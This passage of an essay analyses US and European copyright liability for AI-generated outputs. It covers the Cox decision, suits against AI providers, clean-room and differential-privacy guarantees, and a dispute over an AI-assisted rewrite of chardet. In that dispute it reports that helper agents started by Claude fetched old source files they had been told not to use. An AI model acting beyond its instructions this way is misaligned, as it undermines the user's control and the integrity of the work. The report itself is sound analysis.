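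A general-purpose assistant looks much more like the Betamax than Grokster's software, because it can produce any number of tunes that copy nothing. A provider would lose that advantage if it advertised its music generator as a way to get famous songs without paying for them. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) suggests that copyright owners may also look for evidence in internal messages, product design and workflows made for unauthorized copying. An advertisement offering songs "in the style of" a singer would be weaker evidence, because copyright does not protect a style. This matters in variant A, where the café owner named a singer and the provider may well have encouraged such requests.

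### The billion-dollar verdict against Cox

In 2013 and 2014, Sony Music and other record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite requests and ended with closing the account. Ochoa reports that over those two years Cox closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

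A jury found Cox liable on both grounds, found its infringement willful, and awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, rejected vicarious liability but upheld contributory liability. It reasoned that Cox had kept serving particular customers it expected to infringe again, because it did not want to lose their fees.

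The Supreme Court reversed that decision on March 25, 2026. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, recognized only two ways to prove intent and defined both narrowly. Either the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or it offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had neither encouraged infringement nor offered such a service.

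The record companies objected that this made the safe harbors Congress created in 1998 pointless. These protect online services from liability on certain conditions, such as having a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The companies argued that services hardly need this protection if they face no liability for keeping such customers. Thomas answered that the safe harbors are only defenses and do not themselves make anyone liable.

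Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from what a defendant knew was substantially certain to happen. Cox lacked that knowledge because a notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer could be anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password.

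The disagreement matters for AI providers because they can see instructions and outputs, so they usually know more than Cox did. Before any complaint, though, a provider does not know that this café owner's tune is a copy. If the song's owner then sends proof that ordinary requests keep producing the song, and the provider changes nothing, Sotomayor's approach might support liability for later copies. The majority's rule would require more than the provider's inaction.

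Commentators disagree about the majority's rule. Ochoa objects that the majority overlooks the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further involvement with buyers of its recorders, while Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could learn which accounts were infringing. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, defend the result, arguing that a company that merely transmits data is no more responsible than a power company or a shop that sells network cables. They acknowledge that the decision is less clear for platforms that receive notice of specific infringing material. Their comparison also fits an AI provider badly, because the provider's own system generates the tune instead of carrying a song that someone else chose.

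### What happened to the claims against AI companies

Before *Cox*, claims based on knowledge were advancing in court. In *New York Times v. Microsoft*, several newspapers argued that OpenAI and Microsoft were contributorily liable for infringement by users of their products. Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein let those claims proceed on March 26, 2025. In the opinion explaining his ruling, Stein cited more than 100 pages of sample outputs in the Times's complaint and allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025).

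New York's standard at the time was "actual or constructive knowledge", so a company that contributed materially to infringement could be liable if it had reason to know what its users were doing. Stein applied the same standard to a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis in December 2025, when *Cox* was already before the Supreme Court. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright lawsuits, warned in *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) that the standard might not survive.

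The publishers suing Anthropic also did better with their amended complaint. In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California inferred knowledge from Anthropic's own safeguards. The publishers alleged that Anthropic had built filters after finding their lyrics in outputs, and that it received a notice whenever a user's request triggered one. Anthropic denied this, but at that stage the court had to accept the allegations as true. The reasoning created an awkward incentive for providers not to look for copying, because looking gave copyright owners evidence of knowledge that they might otherwise have lacked.

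*Cox* removed that incentive and ended most of the claims. The publishers withdrew their contributory and vicarious claims against Anthropic on April 20, 2026, in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026). "With prejudice" means they cannot bring the same claims again. The New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI in June, as the litigation blog reported in *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026).

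On August 6, Stein dismissed with prejudice the newspapers' remaining claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users. He also refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add inducement and tailoring theories against Microsoft, because they could have argued these from the start and adding them now would mean reopening the collection of evidence. He therefore did not decide whether those theories could have succeeded. The text of his ruling appears in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

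A group of book authors in the same litigation refused to withdraw. They accused Microsoft of contributing to OpenAI's own copying, not to copying by users, and pointed to the "tailored" supercomputer Microsoft had built to train OpenAI's models. Microsoft (2026) replied in a September 4 brief that customizing a machine for a customer is not the same as tailoring it to infringement, and that the same computer could train a model on licensed or out-of-copyright books. This is a party's argument, but it closely follows the definition in *Cox*.

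Owners have done better when they challenged one component of a product instead of the whole. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors sued over scripts in a toolkit for building language models. The scripts allegedly served only to download and prepare The Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that on May 5, 2026, a California court let the claim continue because the scripts plausibly had no lawful use, even if the rest of the toolkit did. The owner of the café song could try the same approach against a button labeled "remake a hit", but it would be unlikely to work against an ordinary feature for composing tunes.

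Courts have treated ignored complaints less consistently. A photographer sent Twitter more than 100 takedown notices and alleged that it never responded. Six days after *Cox*, a California court let the contributory claim proceed, distinguishing Cox as a company that had at least tried to discourage infringement. By contrast, *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a court in a case about karaoke machines held that eBay did not induce infringement by knowingly leaving listings up. The eBay decision is easier to reconcile with *Cox*, because the *Cox* majority required active encouragement and rejected liability for doing too little.

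The dispute closest to the café example is the film studios' lawsuit against Midjourney, because it concerns what a generator produces for its customers. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claims in July 2026, arguing that the studios had not alleged that it affirmatively encouraged infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios answered that *Cox* still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement. Even if the studios are right about the law, the owner of the café song would need evidence that the provider promoted copying, and returning a copy to someone who asked for an original tune is poor evidence of that.

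### A provider that can filter outputs and charges a subscription

*Cox* did not change vicarious liability, and Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely on it more. The leading online case is *A&M Records v. Napster*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2001. Napster's software let users copy music files from one another's computers. The files never passed through Napster's servers, but Napster kept a central index of their names, so it could search for infringing recordings and block the users who offered them. This gave Napster the right and ability to supervise its users. It charged them nothing, but the court found a financial interest because the free music attracted users whom Napster hoped to make money from later.

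An AI provider has more control over the making of the tune than Napster had. It generates the tune on its own computers and can compare it with a catalogue of known songs before the café owner hears it. It can also close her account. The test is whether the provider can supervise the activity, so it can be met even though filters miss obscure or altered songs. Anthropic did not dispute the control element in its motion against the publishers' amended complaint.

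The provider has much less control over publication. Once the café owner has downloaded the tune, the provider cannot take it out of her advertisement. It can threaten to close her account, but that power is closer to the one the credit card companies had in *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007). They could stop processing payments for websites that allegedly sold infringing pictures, but the Ninth Circuit held that this financial pressure did not amount to control over the infringement.

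Financial interest is harder to prove than control. In *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H. L. Green* (1963), a department store was liable for bootleg records sold at a counter on its premises because it took a share of the counter's sales. But a landlord who collects a fixed rent and does not supervise the tenant is usually not liable. In *Cox*, the Fourth Circuit treated a flat monthly fee much like rent. Cox would have earned the same if every subscriber had stopped infringing, and the record companies had not shown that anyone subscribed or paid more in order to infringe. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision.

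A provider that charges a flat subscription can make the same argument. Many providers also charge by use, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that this could be enough. The publishers alleged that Anthropic earned money each time a user requested their lyrics and again when Claude produced them, and that having the lyrics in the training data made Claude more popular.

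That reasoning is more convincing for users who want existing lyrics than for the café owner. She wanted an original tune, and the provider would have earned the same fee for one. The copied song did not attract her, and she would probably have paid to avoid it. The song's owner can reply that the generator could not write appealing tunes without training on popular songs, so those songs are what customers pay for. But that would be a benefit from training on many works, and the Ninth Circuit requires a benefit from infringement of the plaintiff's own works. The song owner's case is better in variant A, since a customer who names a singer may have chosen the service because it knows that singer's songs.

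Vicarious liability is weakest when the user is most clearly innocent, because it depends on the protected works attracting customers, and a customer who receives one by accident was not seeking it.

### When nobody owes the owner much

The song's owner could prove that the tune is a copy and still recover very little. That would happen if a court accepted each of these propositions:

1. The café owner is the direct infringer, both for making the tune and for publishing it.
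2. She is an innocent infringer and owes close to the minimum.
3. The provider did not make the copy by its own conduct.
4. The provider did not induce infringement or offer a service tailored to it.
5. The provider lacked control over the infringement or a direct financial interest in it.

Providers have good reason to argue for the third. The AI search company Perplexity, which CNN is suing, has argued that it is not liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. If a court accepts that argument and the user is innocent, *Cox* makes it difficult to hold the provider liable on any other basis.

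After *Cox*, the fourth proposition is secure for an ordinary assistant, and the fifth is plausible for one that charges a flat fee. The claim that an innocent user owes almost nothing is less secure, because courts can decline to reduce the damages and the owner can ask for actual losses instead, such as the fee an advertiser would normally pay for the song. For a small local advertisement, that fee might cover most of the harm, if the café can pay it.

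The weakest proposition is that the provider did not make the copy, because the usual reasons for attributing it to the user also make her look less innocent. There is a good case that a user who names a song or pastes in its lyrics made the copy, but she can hardly say she had no reason to suspect copying. A user who gives only a general instruction is much more plausibly innocent, but she had little control over the output. To accept all five propositions about the making of the tune, a court would have to attribute the copy to a user who neither chose the song nor knew of it. The Munich court that ruled against OpenAI attributed copies to the company even when users had asked for particular songs.

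American courts may decide otherwise, since the test of volitional conduct does not clearly fit either party. If a court found that the provider made the tune, the song's owner would have a direct claim against the provider, though not for the publication. So whether the gap exists depends less on *Cox* than on who made the copy.

### Treating the AI system as the infringer

Michael Goodyear's 2024 essay in Issues in Science and Technology proposes that in most cases neither the user nor the provider should be considered the direct infringer. The developer builds the system and the user supplies the prompt, but the system determines the expression in each output. Goodyear would therefore treat the AI system itself as the infringer, as a fictitious legal person. Corporations are also legal persons, but they have their own money and the system would not.

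People and companies would then answer for the system's infringement through secondary liability. A user or provider who encouraged it to infringe would be liable. So would a developer who learned of a specific problem and failed to act, under what Goodyear calls a "notice-and-revision" test. If the song's owner reported that the model kept reproducing the song, the developer would have to take steps to prevent similar copies. Goodyear argues that automatic liability would be worse, because it could discourage new companies from entering the market and would not reliably prevent copying that developers cannot fully control.

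Goodyear's proposal supplies the missing direct infringer, but that infringer would be a legal fiction with no money to pay damages. The proposal's notice-and-revision test relies on knowledge and material contribution, a basis for liability that the Supreme Court has since rejected in *Cox*. As the law stands, a developer could ignore the notice without becoming contributorily liable. Vicarious liability is not an obvious substitute, because Goodyear also wants to avoid making a principal automatically liable for an agent.

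Congress could restore the older rule or, as the Congressional Research Service notes, define material contribution in the statute. Even then, the first owner to discover a copy would get little from a developer that responded promptly to its notice. The notice would mainly protect that owner against later copies and other users against receiving them.

### A duty of care for providers

A European proposal would make a provider's precautions part of the test. It appears in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright Infringements in Output of Generative AI*, a shortened version of a 2025 article in a German law journal. The proposal starts with who determined the infringing content:

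- If the output is based significantly and purposefully on the user's input, the user is directly liable. The provider is then usually not liable even secondarily, because it could not control that input.
- If the prompt was short and open and a defect in training led to the copy, the provider is directly liable.
- If copying a chosen work is part of the system's intended purpose, the user who chooses the work is directly liable, and the provider may be secondarily liable.

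The original café example falls under the rule for short, open prompts. The duty of care matters when the provider did not make the copy itself. This duty comes from the Court of Justice's ruling on YouTube, and the proposal would extend it to copying by AI systems. A provider would be secondarily liable only if it played an indispensable role in the infringement and breached its duty of care. It would breach that duty if it knew or should have known that users were generating infringing outputs and failed to take reasonable technical precautions.

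Those precautions would include training on a large and varied dataset and removing works that appear repeatedly. A provider could not avoid liability by showing that it never intended infringement, which is the main difference from *Cox*.

A legal objection to the extension is that the Court of Justice developed these duties for communicating works to the public, which is a separate right from the right to control copying. A national court could conclude that EU copyright law leaves an intermediary's liability to national rules when the intermediary merely helps someone else make a copy. But Advocate General Szpunar's similar attention to precautions in *Like Company* makes the proposal more plausible.

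The duty would also close only part of the gap. A provider that trained carefully and filtered well could still produce an occasional copy, and the user who received it could be innocent. Under the proposal, the owner might then get an order requiring the provider to prevent further copies, but no compensation from the provider. Supporters could reasonably reply that a careful provider should not pay for every accident, though the owner would be blameless too.

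### Whether a user can answer for the provider's copying

If the provider made the tune, the song's owner might try to hold the café owner secondarily liable for the provider's infringement. Goodyear allows for such liability when a user encourages an AI system to infringe. It would fit a user who lies to get past a refusal, but the café owner did not encourage infringement, and even naming a singer, as in variant A, is far from asking for a copy.

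Vicarious liability is a greater risk because it does not require knowledge. Courts have held venue owners liable when musicians performed songs there without permission. When Congress was preparing the 1976 copyright statute, a committee rejected an amendment that would have exempted these owners when the musicians were independent contractors. A café owner who hires a band can therefore be liable for its choice of songs. She also profits from her advertisement and can reject a tune from the assistant that she dislikes. But she cannot supervise which songs influence the assistant's output the way she can ask a band for its set list and tell it what not to play. The copyright owner would rarely need this theory, because the café owner is already directly liable for publishing the advertisement.

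## A mathematical definition of the blameless user

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026), Aloni Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, asks what a provider could guarantee to a careful user before any copying happens. No provider can promise that its model will never reproduce a protected work, because a user can paste in a song's lyrics and ask for them back. Cohen therefore looks for a narrower guarantee that covers only users who do nothing to cause the copying. Cohen does not claim that such users escape liability under current law, but starts from the premise that strict liability may be unjust when a user has no practical way to tell whether an output copies something.

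### Comparing the model with one that never had the song

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) made the first attempt at such a guarantee, which they called near access-freeness, in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. For each protected work, they imagine a "safe" model trained without it, which could reproduce the work only by coincidence. If the real model behaves almost like the safe one, it cannot be much more likely to reproduce the work.

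They measure the gap between the two models in bits, written *k*. A gap of *k* bits means that no output is more than 2^*k* times as probable from the real model as from the safe one. For a given instruction and a given song, it follows that:

chance that the real model copies the song ≤ 2^*k* × chance that the safe model copies it

Suppose the safe model has a one in a trillion chance of composing the song by accident, and *k* is 10. Since 2^10 is 1,024, the real model's chance is at most about one in a billion.

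The inequality does not protect a user who types out a protected text and asks the model to print it, because the safe model would print it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting a protected text into a word processor, where nobody would hold the software responsible.

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be impractical. A more practical method is to split the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the lower of the two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1. If each half-model has memorized a different song and returns it half the time, the combined model almost never returns either song, because the half-model that wasn't trained on a song gives it almost no probability. This works only if each work stays in one half, and a hit song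 with dozens of covers would probably end up in both.

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) describes a simpler method that needs only one safe model. The system generates several drafts with that model and picks one by any rule. Choosing from 64 drafts can raise the chance of a copy at most 64-fold.

### How a model can pass the test and still copy

Cohen proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still return a protected work word for word to someone who supplies only its ideas. Copyright protects expression, not ideas, so that person has used nothing that belongs to the owner. In Cohen's example, a user asks for rhyming advice about getting through life and coping with fear and loneliness, and receives the full text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

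The proof relies on a deliberately perverse training method. Besides training an ordinary model, it builds a lookup table that lists each work under a description of its ideas. If an instruction matches a description, the system returns the work, and otherwise the ordinary model answers. Now split the data in two, as before:

1. The half-model that has the book returns it with certainty, so it gives every other output a probability of zero.
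2. The half-model without the book gives it a tiny probability, but not zero.
3. The lower of the two probabilities is therefore zero for everything except the book.
4. Rescaling turns the book's tiny probability into certainty.

The inequality still holds, but *k* can differ from one instruction to the next. For this instruction it is so large that the inequality guarantees nothing.

Setting one low limit on *k* for all instructions would not solve the problem, because the limit applies to each answer separately. Suppose a safe model answers every instruction with a fair coin flip. The real model's coin is slightly biased, and the direction of the bias for each instruction depends on a different bit of the training data. If *k* is 0.1, the favored side comes up about 54% of the time. A user who repeats each instruction often enough can work out every bit of the dataset.

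No provider would build either system. The proofs show only that near access-freeness does not by itself rule out copying, and the evidence on realistic systems is mixed. Cohen discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator protected by a variant of the method. A single attempt using the target picture's original caption produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time, but repeating the attempt and keeping the closest result raised the rate to 13.64%. Because the variant differed from the original algorithm, Cohen considers the result strong but not conclusive evidence of weakness. However, *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that, with a newer algorithm of the same family, the personal information an attack extracted was about 90% shorter on average.

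Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if a single fixed procedure can exploit it to copy from any training dataset. Given only the ideas of a work in the dataset, the procedure must produce something substantially similar to a work in that dataset more than 99% of the time. Because the procedure is the same for every dataset, the person following it cannot know the works in advance and cannot be the reason for the copying. Any worthwhile guarantee must exclude tainted training methods, but near access-freeness does not.

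### The clean room and the β-blameless user

Cohen's own definition borrows from a software engineering practice called a clean room. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the computer maker Compaq used one in 1982 to create its own version of the BIOS, the built-in software that starts an IBM PC. One team studied IBM's software and wrote a specification, and a second team wrote a new program from the specification alone. If the second team has never seen the original, any remaining similarity comes from independent creation.

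Cohen imagines a clean room for each protected work. In the café example, the developer would remove the song and everything derived from it, such as covers, sheet music and parodies, from the training data, then retrain the model in the same way. The same café owner, with the same knowledge and habits, would use the new model to make her advertisement. If her advertisement were still substantially similar to the song, the model's training on the song could not be the reason.

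Two definitions follow from this:

- A user is **β-blameless** if her chance of copying in the clean room is at most β. This must hold for every protected work, and whatever she happens to have seen or heard elsewhere. Works that were never in the training data count too.
- A training method is **(κ, β)-clean** if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work when she uses the real model.

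The second definition covers everything the user does with the model, including repeated instructions and her own edits, so it avoids the weakness in near access-freeness that lets a user extract a work bit by bit. Cohen also proves that it excludes tainted training if people can express the same ideas in enough different ways.

The café owner in the original example does well on this test because in the clean room she could reproduce the song only by coincidence. George Harrison would have done badly because he would have brought his memory of "He's So Fine" into the room. A user who pasted in the lyrics would also do badly.

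Naming the singer, as in Variant A, does not necessarily make the café owner blameworthy. The clean room removes one song and its offshoots but leaves the singer's other work, so the owner's request would probably produce another tune in the singer's style. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) uses a related test, whether a system could have generated an output without the protected work, and extends it to whole collections. Removing the singer's entire catalogue would be a much stricter test, because a tune could fail it without copying any particular song. Vyas and colleagues reject that approach in defining near access-freeness for the same reason.

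The definition does not cover Variant B, because the assistant fetched the song instead of learning it in training. A clean room that removed the song from the training data but left it on the web would produce the same copy, and the café owner would wrongly appear to have caused it. To treat her fairly, the clean room would have to remove the song from the search results too.

### What differential privacy can guarantee

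Cohen proves that a developer can meet the definition by combining differential privacy with unusually clean data. Training is differentially private if adding or removing any one item of data barely changes the probability of any result. More precisely, the change can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718, and then add at most δ. The same limit applies to anything a user later does with the model, however many instructions she gives.

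The data must also be "golden", meaning that at most one item in the dataset stems from any one protected work. A golden dataset could contain the cover of the Beatles' album *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the painting is out of copyright. Vyas and colleagues had used the word for data that is licensed or free of copyright. Cohen points out that this would not be enough, because a model trained on many licensed versions of a work could still produce an unlicensed copy.

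For differentially private training on a golden dataset, Cohen's theorem guarantees a risk of at most κ to every β-blameless user if

κ ≥ (e^ε · *N* + 1) · β + *N* · δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ (kappa) | The risk of copying any protected work that the user will tolerate |
| β (beta) | The limit on her chance of copying in the clean room |
| ε (epsilon) | The privacy setting; one training item can multiply a probability by at most e^ε |
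| δ (delta) | A small extra probability that the privacy guarantee allows |
| *N* | The number of protected works that the training data contains, directly or through works that stem from them |

The proof takes four steps:

1. In a golden dataset, removing everything that stems from a song removes at most one item.
2. Differential privacy therefore limits the difference between the clean room and reality. The user's chance of copying that song in the clean room is at most β, so her real chance is at most e^ε · β + δ.
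3. The training data gives access to *N* protected works, so her chance of copying at least one of them is at most *N* times that amount.
4. For protected works with no trace in the training data, the clean room and reality are identical, which adds at most another β.

If ε = 5, *N* = 200,000 and δ = 0, the bound is roughly 30 million times β, since e^5 is about 148. Cohen compares someone writing a wedding toast, who might tolerate a risk of 0.1, with Stephen King writing a bestseller, who might tolerate only 10⁻⁹. β must then be about 3×10⁻⁹ for the toast and 3×10⁻¹⁷ for the bestseller. Cohen gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which fit the bound, as orders of magnitude, only without the factor e^ε.

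The correction matters because Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁶ the bound is about 30, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. At 10⁻⁹ it is about 3%, which might be acceptable to someone writing one wedding toast but not to a business that makes hundreds of advertisements a year.

A smaller dataset and stricter privacy greatly reduce the risk. With 20,000 protected works and ε = 1, a β of 10⁻⁶ gives a risk of about 5%, and 10⁻⁹ gives about 0.005%. But stricter privacy usually requires more random noise in training, which tends to make the model worse.

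Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest, partly because the bound grows with *N*. The third step of the proof treats every protected work as equally risky, although a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. If 200 of the 200,000 works could plausibly resemble what the user is making, and a future theorem could count just those, the wedding toast would need a β of only about 3×10⁻⁶.

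### When the provider would pay

In theory, the definitions also determine who is to blame for a copy when the provider has used differential privacy. The provider is at fault if its data was not golden, and the user is at fault if she was not blameless. Both may be at fault, or neither. Nobody can apply this test directly, because what a user would have done in a clean room can't be observed.

Cohen therefore proposes a simpler rule, under which the provider pays if the copied work appears too often in its training data. Experts for each side can examine the data and testify about what they find. The rule doesn't depend on the user's conduct, whereas existing vendor indemnities may require reconstructing in detail how she made the work. A provider could reduce its liability by cleaning its data, or buy golden data from a supplier that accepts the liability.

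If the café owner's tune copies a hit with many recordings and covers online, the provider would pay, and she would not have to prove anything about her state of mind. She would pay if it copies an obscure song that appears once in the data. Cohen's theorem shows that a blameless user is unlikely to copy such a song, but only if the provider trained with differential privacy. The rule would be fairer if the provider also had to pay whenever it had trained without differential privacy.

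The rule can also protect users who copy on purpose. A user who pastes in half the lyrics of a hit song and keeps asking for the rest would qualify, because the song appears many times in the data. Providers would probably want an exception for deliberate copying, but that would bring back some of the arguments about conduct that Cohen wants to avoid.

### The assumptions that nobody can check

Cohen acknowledges that not even the user can check whether she is β-blameless. A β of 10⁻⁹ means one accident in a billion attempts, which no practical experiment could confirm. Cohen replies that people manage to avoid copying every day despite constant exposure to protected works, and adds, "I can't shake the belief that I could do it." That is plausible for a long story or a detailed picture, but less convincing for a short melody, because simple tunes have fewer notes to vary and so coincide more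 often.

Obtaining golden data is a more immediate obstacle. Someone has to decide whether any two items share a protected source. That is a legal judgment, and it may depend on works outside the dataset. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a leading model from scratch is "hopeless". If a dataset is only partly golden, the protection still applies to each work that meets the condition.

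Cohen suggests fine-tuning an existing model on a small golden dataset, but this does nothing about songs the existing model has already memorized. The clean room changes only the fine-tuning data, so those songs would still be in the model when the imaginary café owner used it. If the model reproduced one, she would be blameworthy under the definition, even though she had done nothing to cause it. A deployer that fine-tuned someone else's music model could therefore offer its customers very little based on this theorem.

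### Why the mathematics is not a legal defense

Lee and colleagues argue that near access-freeness misunderstands copyright law, because a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that the defense fails. If the output is substantially similar to a song in the training data, the user had access to the song through the model, and it makes no difference that a safe model might have produced the same tune. Any protection comes from making a similar output less likely. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (2024) also separates the chance of producing an infringing output from what counts as a defense once someone has sued.

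The same limit applies to Cohen's framework. An American court that found the café owner's tune substantially similar to the song would not accept β-blamelessness as a defense. The framework is more useful before a dispute, for estimating risk, or in a contract that says who pays. It might also support an argument for changing the law.

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) objects to the whole approach of borrowing from privacy. The paper argues that such methods restrict too much because they limit the influence of every work, even though copyright leaves everyone free to use facts, ideas and works whose protection has expired, and sometimes permits copying of protected expression. It argues that they can also restrict too little when protected expression appears in many works, because limiting the influence of each work does not limit their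 combined influence.

Cohen accepts both points but calls the claim that copyright reduces to privacy a straw man. Cohen aims for a condition sufficient to prevent copying, not a complete account of copyright. Such a condition can restrict too much but not too little, which is why Cohen requires golden data. The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't remove the burden on a developer that has to treat public-domain and protected works alike, though a song whose copyright has expired can appear in a golden dataset any number of times.

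Vyas and colleagues point out that a model whose weights contained its entire training set would violate differential privacy, but could satisfy their definition, near access-freeness, if it never reproduced the works. This difference could matter in Europe because the Munich court views weights as a copy if a service could reproduce a song from them. A provider might therefore satisfy near access-freeness and still infringe.

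### An AI rewrite of chardet

A dispute over chardet, a Python program that guesses which character encoding a text file uses, gives some idea of how these concepts apply outside a proof. People download it more than 130 million times a month. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a license that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, its maintainer since 2012, released version 7. He had rewritten it with Anthropic's Claude and put it under the MIT license, which has very few conditions. Pilgrim objected that people with ample exposure to the old code had not carried out a clean-room rewrite and had no right to change the license (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

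In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard agrees that the process only approximated a clean room. He had worked on the old code for more than a decade, and he says Claude's training data included it. When he asked Claude to describe the old program from memory, it explained much of the design correctly, with some errors. He started the rewrite in an empty folder and told Claude not to look at the old code, but his logs show that old files reached Claude several times, sometimes at his own request. In the most serious case, helper agents that Claude had started fetched a 567-line file without being asked to, two days after the new detection engine was finished.

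Blanchard mainly argues that version 7 does not resemble the original. A plagiarism checker that ignores variable names and formatting found at most 1.30% similarity between versions 6 and 7, whereas successive older releases usually scored above 80%. Corbet observes that a low score does not prove the new code is independent, because a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low, and most people would still call it derived from the original. Blanchard replies that the structure is new as well. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, while the new one passes each file through 12 stages in sequence. Willison reports that Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, noted that nobody had identified any protected expression that survived into version 7.

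Cohen's clean room would require Anthropic to retrain Claude without chardet or anything that stems from it, and Blanchard to repeat the project. Nobody is likely to do that for one library. It is also unnecessary if version 7 is not substantially similar to the old code, because under Cohen's framework there would then be no copying for anyone to answer for. Pilgrim's complaint about the process would not matter on its own. On the evidence so far, Blanchard has the better case, although Corbet's translation example shows why a court would have to compare structure as well as wording.

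If someone did find a copied passage, it would matter a great deal how the copying happened. Blanchard knew the original better than almost anyone, so he would struggle to show that he wouldn't have reproduced the passage in a clean room. Anthropic's training data almost certainly contained many copies of such a popular library, so it was not golden. Both would be at fault on Cohen's theoretical account, but only Anthropic would have to pay under the payment rule. If the passage came from the file that the helper agents fetched, no precaution in training would have prevented the copying. The logs would be much better evidence than a count of copies in the training data.

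A stricter clean room would use a model that had never been trained on the original. In 2025 Hanmongkolchai tested a version in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote detailed instructions and Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, wrote the code. Comma solved 21% of a set of editing tasks at the first attempt, up from 9% without help, while Gemini working alone solved 58%. Some restricted code may still have entered Comma's training data, because people often republish such code online under the wrong license.

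Developers have not waited for a better method. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a free suite that recreates seven Adobe applications. Its developer reportedly built it with Claude and calls it a clean-room reimplementation, but it is unclear how much of the code Claude wrote. *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple computers, switched from the MIT license to the stricter GPL in response to AI-assisted "license laundering". The switch will help against rewrites only if courts treat them as derived from the original, because a program that copies no protected expression does not need the original author's permission.

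## When an assistant's output counts as a defective product

Under Cohen's proposed payment rule, a provider would pay because of what its training data contained, whatever the user did. American law already treats the makers of physical goods similarly. A company that sells a defective product must compensate the people it injures, even if the company took care and the injured person never bought anything from it. This helps someone who relied on an AI assistant only if the assistant or its output is a product and product law covers the loss. American courts disagree about whether either is a product. The café owner otherwise resembles the people this law was made for, but her claim would fail almost everywhere because product law doesn't cover her kind of loss.

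### Three kinds of defect and two tests for a design

American courts distinguish three kinds of defect:

| Defect | What is wrong | In a kettle | In an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | One item departs from the maker's own design | One handle in 10,000 has a crack | A damaged file makes one customer's copy of the model give dangerous answers |
| Design | Every item follows the design, but the design is unreasonably dangerous | The spout spills when the kettle is full | A chatbot popular with teenagers has no age check |
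| Warning | The maker did not tell users about a danger | No notice that the outside gets hot | No notice that answers about drug doses are unreliable |

If each tune is a separate product, a copied tune resembles the cracked handle. It is a rare item that did not come out as the provider intended, and the provider's care in making the others is no defense. If the product is the model, every customer uses the same weights and nothing went wrong in producing them, so a complaint about copying has to be about the design. American courts have so far examined the whole app instead of single answers, so most of the argument has been about design.

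Courts judge a design by one of two tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the other test, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury at an acceptable cost. California has allowed either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under California's version of the second test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states expect the injured person to propose the alternative design.

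The consumer test concerns expectations of safety, and a copied tune is not dangerous in the ordinary sense, even though someone who asks for an original tune surely expects not to receive an existing song. A filter for known songs would be an obvious alternative design, but the provider would answer that such a filter misses altered melodies and blocks some lawful ones.

### Why the maker answers for a danger the buyer cannot see

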